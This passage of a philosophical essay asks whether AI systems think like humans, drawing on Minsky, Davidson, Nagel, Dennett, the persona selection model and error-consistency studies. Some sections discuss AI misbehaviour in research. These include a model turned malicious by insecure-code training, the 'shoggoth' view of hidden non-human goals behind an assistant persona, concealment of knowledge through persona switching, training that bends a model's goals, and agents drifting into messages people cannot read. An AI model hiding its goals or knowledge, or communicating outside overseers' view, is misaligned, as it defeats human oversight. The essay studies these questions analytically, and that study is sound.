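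Pachocki starts from a similar premise but draws a more cautious conclusion. He writes that machine intelligence comes from "a fundamentally different process" than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default, or that it extends them to new situations as a person would. Someone could accept this claim about the burden of proof and still think that a particular AI probably does share human principles, just as a bank can believe its cashiers are honest and still audit them.

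The cautious version is hard to fault, but the stronger prediction depends on a rule that different origins produce different minds, and this rule has exceptions. Dolphins descend from land mammals and sharks do not, but both have streamlined bodies because that shape reduces drag in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves compare AI with convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same useful ability. They use flight to show that the means of achieving an ability can differ and that each will fail in different conditions. But the example also shows that similar demands can produce similar abilities.

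The comparison with the octopus also gives little weight to the human writing that language models learn from. An octopus gets hungry and a language model does not, but only the model has processed a vast number of human descriptions of hunger. The model is less like humans than the octopus is in its bodily needs, but it may be more like them in its concepts.

### Birds and aircraft

Whitby, and Hayes and Ford, wanted AI researchers to stop imitating people, just as aircraft engineers had stopped copying birds. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, while an aircraft uses fixed wings for lift and an engine for thrust.

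Aircraft do show that a machine can match a natural ability by other means. But as Whitby himself noted, birds and aircraft obey the same laws. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. Suppose an airliner's wings carry 49 times as much weight per square metre as an albatross's, in the same air and with the same C. The airliner must then fly seven times as fast, because 7² is 49. Feathers and aluminium make no difference to this. Both wings will also stall, losing much of their lift, if they tilt too steeply. The comparison therefore supports shared principles as much as different mechanisms.

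It also simplifies the history. The Wright brothers gave up flapping but kept learning from birds. They watched how soaring birds kept their balance, and they steered their aircraft by twisting its wings.

The history of AI fits the comparison even less well. Neural networks, whose inventors borrowed loosely from the brain, have overtaken symbolic AI, which took its methods largely from logic. Their success could count in favor of imitating nature, though the imitation is rough, since brain cells do not seem to learn by the procedure engineers use to train these networks.

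The weakest premise in the comparison with flight is that thinking also has general laws. Nobody has an equation for thought comparable to the lift equation. If such laws exist, they would limit how far any thinker could differ from us.

### Minsky's case for shared ideas

Marvin Minsky thought he could name some of these limits. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), an essay for a book about extraterrestrial life, he asked whether people and beings from another planet could converse. He thought they could, provided the visitors wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak". He was not writing about AI, but the arguments apply to any thinker with limited resources.

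Minsky called one argument "economics". Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it must use them efficiently. If a scene has 50 features, each of which may or may not matter, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to select among them, or about a quadrillion. An animal that treated each combination as new would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from experience. Grouping features into objects solves this, since a cup remains a cup when the light changes. In the same way, Minsky expected any intelligence to have ideas of cause and goal, and to break hard problems into easier ones. His model was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. He could not prove that every intelligence would use its method, but he knew of no other idea with comparable power.

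Agüera y Arcas gives a more recent version of the point. A child can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but three-digit numbers have 900 × 900, or 810,000, products, so a learner with limited memory does better to find a method of multiplying. He told Crockett that this is why prediction, compression and understanding are closely related.

Minsky's other argument, "sparseness", came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They examined Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. Starting with the shortest lists, they looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky inferred that any mind that develops by trying simple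 processes first will discover counting long before it finds an alternative.

He also explained why arithmetic has no near-alternatives. A few rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are few short lists of rules. Ten binary digits, for example, can encode only 1,024 lists, which can produce at most 1,024 systems. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one of the others were almost the same as arithmetic.

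Minsky suggested making a small change to arithmetic to see what happens. Suppose 139 and 145 are the same number. Their difference, 6, must then be 0, and 4 + 5, which is 9, must be 3. The result is like a clock with six hours. This arithmetic has uses, but a shepherd who counted this way could not tell nine sheep from three. As a schoolboy, Minsky had spent days trying to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus. Each attempt either gave wrong answers or ended with no signs at all.

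Minsky's argument from sparseness is strong for arithmetic but gets weaker as ideas become more complicated. He conceded that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also accepted that beings far more advanced than us might have concerns we could not understand. His experiment started with the simplest machines and worked upwards, whereas engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers that are there from the start. Whether separately trained networks arrive at similar internal representations has to be tested by experiment.

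Thinkers can also differ greatly in how much computation they can do. Deep Blue could check vastly more positions than Kasparov, so it relied mainly on search, while he relied on experience. Both had to limit their computation, but they ended up with different methods. Thinkers can also share ideas without following the same steps, as when people multiply 17 by 24 in different ways but are all doing the same arithmetic.

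Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has a much broader idea of alien intelligence. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines viewing Earth and a planet covered in swirling patterns from a spacecraft. By his Principle of Computational Equivalence, what is visible on Earth is computationally no more sophisticated than the swirls, so the swirls should count as intelligent too. Minsky had already considered whether storms and streams might be intelligent, and replied that there is no sense in using the same word if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours. Minsky has the better argument if intelligence means achieving goals by using information, since a storm has no goals.

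### Learning from the human record

Minsky's argument would apply to a mind from any planet, but another reason to expect familiar thinking applies only to AI made on Earth. An essay published by Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers write for general readers, made this case before today's language models existed, predicting that the more machines learned, the more recognisably human their thinking would become.

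According to the essay, a machine with general intelligence will need general knowledge of the world, and the largest available store of it is the electronic record of human life. To make sense of those words and pictures, the machine has to find the features that best account for them. People produced the record, so these will mostly be features that people notice and care about. The machine will therefore have broadly human concepts, and may even apply emotional and ethical labels much as we do. It will not need a human body, because people's physical experience has left traces in the record too.

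The author called this "tentative and at least a little playful", and allowed for some differences. A machine that sees the records of enormous numbers of people might come to model them less as individuals than as one complex system. The forecast about data was a good one, since developers later trained language models on vast amounts of human writing. It also gives a reason to expect training to produce minds like ours, whereas the argument about possible minds gives no reason to expect one sort of mind over another.

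The weakest step is the inference that a system that models people must think as they do. A detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal anything. The human record also contains far more of the results of thinking than of the thinking itself. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that AI models now solve increasingly complicated problems without directly reproducing mathematicians' usual practices, such as trying special cases and generalising from them. Yet the models' training data would include proofs that people found that way. This is an expert impression, since Klowden and Tao did not measure what happens inside the models, but it is a plausible example of learning to produce human-looking work without learning the human method.

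### The assistant as a character

The detective can model a burglar without becoming one, but he could also play the burglar in a reconstruction. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think something like this role-play happens when people talk to an AI assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Their account follows the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a network learns to predict text of every kind. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story convincingly, the network has to track what each of them wants and believes. By learning from a huge number of texts, it becomes able to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward helpful and accurate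 replies. On this account, the rewards bring out and refine one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it.

The question of whether the machine thinks like a person can therefore have one answer for the Assistant and another for the network. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would with a character in a novel, but risky to speak of the network's. A network that can play thousands of characters is unlike any human author, even if each character is familiar.

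Some of the best evidence comes from training with unexpected effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The code mentions nothing of the kind, but a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general. The code was essentially the same, but it now came from a character who was following instructions.

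The model also explains some odd remarks. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Developers had no reason to train it to say this, but a human shopkeeper in a story might well say it.

The persona selection model may be hard to prove wrong. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, the network may be playing the character badly, just as an author who thinks that water boils at 50°C cannot write a well-informed chemist. That is reasonable, but it could mean that human behaviour counts as support for the model while inhuman behaviour is dismissed as bad acting. They do say that the model would be undermined by text that serves a purpose other than portraying the character, as when an author hides coded messages to readers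 in the dialogue.

### Who is behind the mask?

Supporters of a rival view think the human-like character is a disguise. They compare the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a mask. In their view, the network is an agent with its own non-human goals. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals, and it might stop in unusual circumstances.

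Marks and colleagues contrast this with what they call the operating system view. On that view, the network runs a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. The network therefore has no more purpose in controlling the Assistant than the laws of physics have in controlling people.

They also describe a possibility in between, in which the network has a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole conceals what it knows. There is a close human parallel in a company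 that sends reporters to a spokesman whom nobody has briefed.

There are reasons to expect a language model's behaviour to come mostly from the human-like characters it simulates. After pre-training, a network can already simulate people with all kinds of goals, and developers then train it to behave as a helpful person would. Adapting an existing character should be easier than building a new kind of agent from nothing. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which has repeatedly modified the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates. But they also point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing a human game. A network can therefore learn to pursue a goal skilfully without human characters to copy, and enough post-training might lead a language model to do the same.

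Ordinary conversation cannot decide between these views, because a well-disguised agent and a sincere character would say the same things. Text outside the usual chat format gives better evidence. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a network might after pre-training alone. They take this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since an agent with steady goals should show some sign of them outside a chat.

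Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the task, with heads meaning an easy probability problem about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the network has to continue the *user's* words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, including some with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the same network typically gave each result about a 50% chance.

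The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the network still only predicts text, as it did after pre-training. But believers in the shoggoth can say that the network has preferences of its own, and defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues add that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. They do not think the evidence settles the matter.

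A better test would repeat the coin experiment with two characters, one who loves poetry and hates arithmetic and another with the opposite tastes. If the predicted result changed with the character, the preference would probably belong to the character. If it stayed the same, the remaining explanations would be a hidden agent or leakage from the Assistant. The strongest evidence for a hidden agent would be steady pursuit of a goal the Assistant does not have, whichever character was speaking, because leakage could not easily explain that.

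Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give goals without a character behind them more opportunity to develop. They had not noticed their model becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, though this was an impression, not a measurement. Pachocki is more doubtful. He argues that a model with generally well-meaning thoughts can learn, through enough training on very hard objectives, to bend those thoughts to reach the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. If he is right, developers cannot count on the Assistant's good character to survive such training. But people also rationalize when they have difficult targets to meet, so a model that learned to do the same would be less trustworthy but would not think any less like a human.

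## Whether there could be thought we could not recognise as thought

The shoggoth debate is about a system that speaks ordinary English, so both sides know what it said. A thinker whose words or signals nobody could translate would be a harder case, and some philosophers doubt that the idea of such a thinker is coherent.

### Davidson's argument from translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that people from different cultures or periods might see the world through entirely different systems of concepts. He assumed that a system of concepts goes with a language, so he asked whether there could be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

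His argument starts from everyday interpretation. Two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them admires the "handsome yawl". Both words name two-masted sailing boats, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if she has good eyesight and a clear view, she more probably uses "yawl" for what her friend calls a ketch. Her friend works out what she means by assuming that she is right about the boat. Davidson thought that anyone interpreting a completely unknown language would have to proceed in the same way:

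1. To credit a speaker with detailed beliefs, an interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean.
2. To work out what the words mean, the interpreter has to know a good deal about what the speaker believes.
3. At the start the interpreter knows neither, and can tell at best which sentences the speaker accepts as true.
4. The only way to begin is to assume that most of those sentences really are true, and to match each one with something that the interpreter can see is true when the speaker accepts it.
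5. Any speaker the interpreter comes to understand will therefore turn out to agree with the interpreter about most things.
6. If the method fails completely, the interpreter has no grounds for saying that the sounds express beliefs at all.
7. So nobody could ever be in a position to judge that another thinker's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

Philosophers call the assumption in step 4 the principle of charity. For Davidson, interpretation cannot begin without this assumption, so making it is not an act of kindness.

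Step 7 is about what anyone could judge, so a sceptic can accept it and still say that untranslatable thinkers might exist without our knowing. Davidson saw that he could not simply decree that whatever we can't translate isn't language, and he tried to rule out such thinkers with an argument about truth. He argued that a completely foreign system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must state, for each of its sentences, what has to be the case for that sentence to be true. An English theory of truth for German, for example, will state that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we have no understanding of truth apart from translation, and so no clear idea of a language that is true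 but untranslatable.

This is the weakest part of Davidson's case. Tarski's requirement specifies what a theory of truth written in English must contain. If nobody can write such a theory for a language, it does not follow that the language contains no truths. People can also have good reason to think a sentence is true without knowing what it says, as when a visitor to a mathematics seminar sees a theorem on the board. Davidson could answer that somebody else in the room can explain the theorem in English.

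Davidson imagined that people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. They might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had understood *them*. That doubt would be reasonable in the first week of contact, but much less so after the Saturnians had given us accurate directions and weather forecasts for years. If they then told us that Plutonians discuss matters for which English has no words, we would have some evidence that this was true. A language model used to describe the workings of another machine would be in the Saturnians' position.

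Davidson's case against *partial* failure of translation is more limited. He accepted that one language may have a simple word with no match in another, and he thought such local gaps intelligible because translation succeeds around them. But he denied that anyone could draw a clear line between having different concepts and having different opinions. He also did not conclude that all thinkers share one system of concepts, because he argued that if it makes no sense to call two systems different, it makes no sense to call them the same.

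Even if the argument is sound, it allows for a thinker who agrees with us about snow, boats and the weather but also has some concepts we lack. Because a language model learned from human writing, it is a much better candidate for this partial strangeness than for total strangeness.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He read Davidson as holding that whatever exists must be something people could conceive of, and he regarded this as a form of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, describes Nagel's complaint as being that such views cut reality down to our size.

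*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs the exchange between Nagel and his opponents. Nagel considers people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They will never understand some things that other people can, but those things are still real. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above these people's. Such beings might understand things that no human could ever conceive of. Nagel argues that general ideas such as existence and truth let us say that there may be such things, even if we can say nothing more specific about them. His opponents reply that these general ideas extend no further than our more specific ones.

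Edward objects that Nagel explains only why his own view is the natural one, and never discusses Davidson's argument from Tarski for abandoning that view. This is a fair criticism of Nagel's chapter. But if the argument from Tarski is as weak as it seems, Nagel needs little more than his comparison.

The comparison supports the possibility of thoughts we could not have much more strongly than the possibility of thinking we could not *recognise*. A nine-year-old who overhears her parents discussing a mortgage may not understand it, but she knows they are talking about something. She can see them looking at papers, and a few months later the family moves house.

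Edward has a better way to separate what people can say from what they can understand. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game and asks why one player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show her on the board. The child still can't follow, and tests show that she will never follow any but the simplest cases. She has every concept in the explanation. Her difficulty may just be the amount of detail. If the losing player had 35 possible replies on each of three turns, a full explanation would have to cover 35³, or 42,875, lines of play.

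Edward uses this example to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson can hold that our language could state every truth and still admit that some of those statements would be too hard for any of us to understand. If so, a machine might have thoughts beyond human understanding without having any alien concepts.

### Dennett's test of prediction

Another American philosopher, Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed a test for belief that does not require translation. He described three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what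 it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance has beliefs in the fullest sense.

One worry is that everything will pass the test. Dennett pointed out that we could describe the lectern in front of him as believing that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern does stay put, as predicted, but everyone already knew it would, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. Attributing beliefs to a chess computer adds a great deal, because it narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

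A thermostat falls somewhere between the lectern and the chess computer. Dennett was willing to grant it a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But these beliefs are hardly about rooms, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. He then imagined giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, the device would be suited to fewer other jobs. Eventually, he thought, it would make sense to say it had beliefs about heat and this particular room.

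Dennett also considered whether beliefs might exist only in an observer's interpretation. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. A Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. The human gathers that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way, so he predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after a vast calculation that includes the car's braking at a junction five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concluded that a Martian who did not see people as having beliefs would be missing a real pattern.

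On this account, even observers much cleverer than the thinker could fail to recognise its thinking. But Dennett's Martians miss it because they don't look for it. Dennett argued that they must have the *concepts* of belief and desire, because they predict and communicate, and so must think of themselves as having beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance can be applied without a shared language, as Dennett did even with clams, but it requires some idea of what the creature wants. His basic list of desires for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which would be a poor guide to a machine with none of those needs. Such a machine might move stones around a yard in no apparent order. Observers who tried to predict its choices by colour, size and weight would do no better than chance. If someone then used a compass and discovered that it was sorting the stones by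 magnetism, its behaviour would become easy to predict.

If the machine had a goal that no human could formulate, there would be no equivalent of the compass. Observers might still notice that whenever they moved a stone, the machine put it back. Persistence despite interference is evidence of a goal, even when nobody knows what the goal is. A thinker would be completely unrecognisable only if it also concealed that evidence, or if its goals left no trace in its behaviour.

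Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, is less optimistic, and sees no particular reason to think that people would recognise an extraterrestrial intelligence. She points out that other creatures do not recognise ours, and gives the example of moths, which eat holes in the most extraordinary Kashmiri embroideries. But people, unlike moths, look for signs of intelligence and build instruments to help. The example therefore shows that some observers cannot recognise some minds, but not that there are minds humans cannot recognise.

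### The lion and the ocean

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein says that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes travellers in a strange country who have mastered the language but still cannot make sense of the people. His point seems to be that understanding takes a shared way of life as well as a shared vocabulary. Davidson could reply that we would have no reason to call the lion's noises talk unless we had understood some of them. If the lion said it was hungry and then ate, we would have understood that much, and nobody would doubt that it had something to say, even if it puzzled us in many other ways.

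The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is harder to interpret. It covers a planet that circles two suns, and scientists begin to suspect that it is more than water when they find it correcting the planet's unstable orbit. Over several generations they name and classify the enormous structures that rise from its surface. The ocean also sends them living copies of people from their memories, but they never learn why it does any of this.

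The ocean does poorly on Dennett's test. A wish to keep the orbit stable would explain one thing it does, but the scientists can predict almost nothing else. They have strong evidence of control but very little evidence of particular beliefs. Davidson's argument suggests they are not justified in calling the ocean a thinker. They might answer that they can suspect something is thinking before they know any of its thoughts, and that their evidence justifies suspicion, though not certainty.

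### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues begin with *Solaris*, but their own claim is about a partial gap. They define M as all the distinctions that a particular language model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to human concepts. Whatever is left over, if anything, they call X:

X = M \ H

The members of X are *xeno-representations*. A model could have some of them and still share most of our concepts, so this is the kind of local gap Davidson found intelligible.

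Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model with one internal state for love and another for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. If each state is a list of numbers, averaging the two lists gives a state halfway between them. People have words for points between love and hate, such as ambivalence and indifference, but none for a point between love and a theorem. Pierucci and colleagues admit that the halfway state's existence alone means nothing. It would matter only if the model used it, so that moving the model's internal state along the line between the two changed its output in a steady and repeatable way.

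They also ask why researchers keep finding familiar representations, such as sentiment, location and refusal, if there is room for so many strange ones. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found extraterrestrials in such a large universe. They answer that researchers usually choose a human concept first and then search for it inside the model. This bias is real, so the shortage of strange findings is only weak evidence that strange representations are rare, but the bias isn't evidence that they exist. Familiar concepts may also be common because models learn from human writing, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

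Pierucci and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar concepts could arise when AI agents train together on a shared task. The rewards may favour messages that are useful to other agents over messages that people can read. In experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that had first learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it once their training rewarded only success at a task. An unreadable message may still express a familiar idea, as a coded telegram does, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could also change the distinctions the messages express.

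The size of X depends on what counts as an "adequate" human counterpart. If the match has to be exact, even two people's concepts of a cup may not match, since they will disagree about some mugs and bowls. If a rough match is enough, "upset expectation" may do for the pattern that links deceptive promises with avoided musical chords. Pierucci and colleagues do not set a threshold, and without one nobody can say how large X is.

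### Counting the descriptions

They use set theory to show how many possible distinctions lie beyond human description. Let Z be the set of all internal states that a network could be in at a given point in its processing. In the broadest sense, any subset of Z counts as a property, shared by exactly the states in that subset.

1. Every description that scientists can give is a finite string of symbols.
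2. One could list all such strings, starting with the shortest and going through each length in alphabetical order. They are therefore *countable*, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any.
3. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties with finite descriptions are countable too.
4. If the network's activity can take any value on a continuous scale, Z is infinite.
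5. The subsets of an infinite set are not countable.
6. So some properties of the network have no finite description.

Step 5 is a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. To prove it, suppose someone claims to have a complete numbered list of properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We pick out a series of states, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and note in a table which states have which properties. We then construct a new property, D, by reversing the entries on the table's diagonal, so that each state zₙ has D exactly when it lacks Pₙ.

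| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **in** | out | in | in |
| P₂ | out | **out** | in | out |
| P₃ | in | in | **in** | out |
| P₄ | out | in | out | **in** |
| D | out | in | out | out |

D differs from P₁ at z₁, from P₂ at z₂, and so on for every entry, so it is not on the list. The same method will find something missing from any other list.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about AI. For one thing, it shows that every language leaves some properties undescribed, but not that any single property is undescribable in all languages. Someone who had the full list could describe D in a richer language by explaining how to construct it from the list.

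Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. A list of 1,024 zeros and ones, less than a page long, can describe any one of these properties completely by showing which states have it. Most of these lists cannot be shortened much. There are so few short strings that, in any given code, fewer than one property in a thousand has a description even eleven digits shorter than the full list. Pierucci and colleagues accept that for real machines the problem is the length of the descriptions. In a large model, the full list for a single property would be far too long to write down.

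They also accept that most of these properties have nothing to do with how the network thinks. A random collection of states is a property in the mathematical sense, but a representation has to track some regularity across different inputs and reliably affect what the network does next. The counting argument does not show how many properties meet that condition.

The argument also applies to things other than AI. If the height of the mercury in a thermometer can take any value on a continuous scale, a thermometer also has uncountably many properties, almost none of which has a finite description. This does not imply that thermometers use concepts that people lack. Human brains have indescribable properties in the same sense, so the argument gives no reason to think that a network is stranger than a human brain.

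Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts, and the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical. In one example, the "echoid", activating a pattern makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a particular feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues concede that people could describe the echoid completely once they found it, so by the paper's own definition it would belong in H.

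By their standards, a real candidate for unrecognisable thought would be a pattern that researchers can identify but repeatedly fail to interpret. This test has the same weakness that Hayes and Ford found in the Turing test, because a failure to find something counts as a result. Researchers may still find an interpretation later.

### Alien content and new words

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the ordinary sense. They start from plain observations, such as that a model answers questions, and reason that answering requires knowledge and that knowledge involves belief. At the end, they speculate that models might also have "alien" contents, thoughts that fall outside human systems of concepts.

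Their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), suggests how that could be possible. Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. People used the word "water" to talk about H₂O long before anyone knew what water was made of. Cappelen and Dever want to apply such theories to AI, after removing the parts that fit only humans. A state inside a machine could then be about some feature of the world even if neither the machine nor its makers could identify it.

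This makes the idea of alien content intelligible but does not show that such content exists. It also fits Davidson's argument better than one might expect, because Cappelen and Dever's evidence that models think at all comes from answers people understand. Any alien thoughts would therefore have to belong to a mind we had already partly interpreted.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words to communicate these concepts. Some of the new words would teach machines precise human concepts, and others would give people names for machine concepts. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to carry precise information. As a demonstration, they created a "length" word that controls the length of a language model's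 responses and a "diversity" word that makes its responses more varied.

Both words stand for ideas people already had, so the demonstration supports the first half of the proposal, in which people teach machines, more than the second, in which people learn from them.

A new word also does not guarantee a new concept. Davidson imagined being a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of feelings and thoughts. He pointed out that the minister could not tell from the vocabulary alone whether anyone had obeyed, because people might use the new phrases to express the old ideas. The same problem would arise if researchers named a pattern inside a model and then used the name loosely for something familiar. It would be better evidence that they had learned the model's concept if they could sort new examples as the model does, without looking inside it.

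### Lacking a concept and being unable to learn it

That kind of learning is possible when people merely lack a concept. Edward gives the example of someone who has never seen snow. They may be unable to think about it, but can learn the idea within a minute of seeing it fall. Physicists before Einstein had no concept of simultaneity as relativity defines it, but students now learn it from textbooks. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero. If the distinctions in X are like these concepts, they will stop being alien once somebody explains them.

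Claims about AI often blur this difference. Frasca-Spada discusses halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found using a neural network trained on a couple of thousand molecules. Halicin worked by a mechanism that was new to the researchers. She quotes Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who wrote that the AI had detected aspects of reality that humans "have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect". The first part may well be true, but halicin does not support the second, much larger claim, since people might yet work out what the network had detected. Frasca-Spada asks whether the obstacle is a difference in kind or only a huge difference in processing power.

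If it is processing power, people are in the position of Edward's chess child. Suppose a model sorts molecules by a rule that combines a thousand chemical measurements. A chemist may understand each measurement but be unable to keep the whole rule in mind. She could still apply it perfectly with a computer to do the calculations. Whether she would then have the model's concept depends on what having a concept requires. If it requires only the ability to sort cases correctly, she would have it with the computer's help. If it also requires some grasp of what the cases have in common, she may never have it.

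## What the errors of AI systems show

If a person and a machine each sort 950 of a thousand pictures correctly, they may still have made their fifty mistakes on different pictures. Mistakes reveal more about method than correct answers do, because a question often has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Someone who answers 388 for 17 × 24, for example, probably forgot to carry. Researchers now study the mistakes of AI systems in the same way, to find out how closely they resemble people's.

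### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of whether two observers fail on the same items, which they called error consistency. Counting agreements is not enough, since two accurate observers will agree on most items by luck. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of items that both get right or both get wrong is

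c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa (κ) is 0 when the observers agree only as often as chance predicts, 1 when they fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, c_exp, would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The actual share depends on how many of their 20 mistakes are on the same pictures.

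| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In the middle row, the person and the classifier agree on 68 pictures, which is no more than expected by chance. The measure also counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if the person calls a cat a dog and the classifier calls it a truck.

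Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to an experiment in which ten people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories. Some pictures combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

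Classifiers of this kind tend to rely on texture and people on outline, which could explain much of the gap. But consistency was also close to zero for line drawings, which have hardly any texture. On both kinds of picture, classifiers that scored higher on ordinary photographs made errors that were no more like people's.

CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better. It led a ranking based partly on how well a network's activity predicts the firing of neurons in primate brains, yet its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. A network can therefore resemble a brain by one internal measure and still make mistakes unlike those people make. These networks all date from the 2010s, so the figures are historical, but the method works on any system that takes the same test as people.

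### Pictures that fool classifiers

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Researchers call such altered photographs adversarial examples. In a famous one, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, a network correctly labelled the original picture a panda but labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence.

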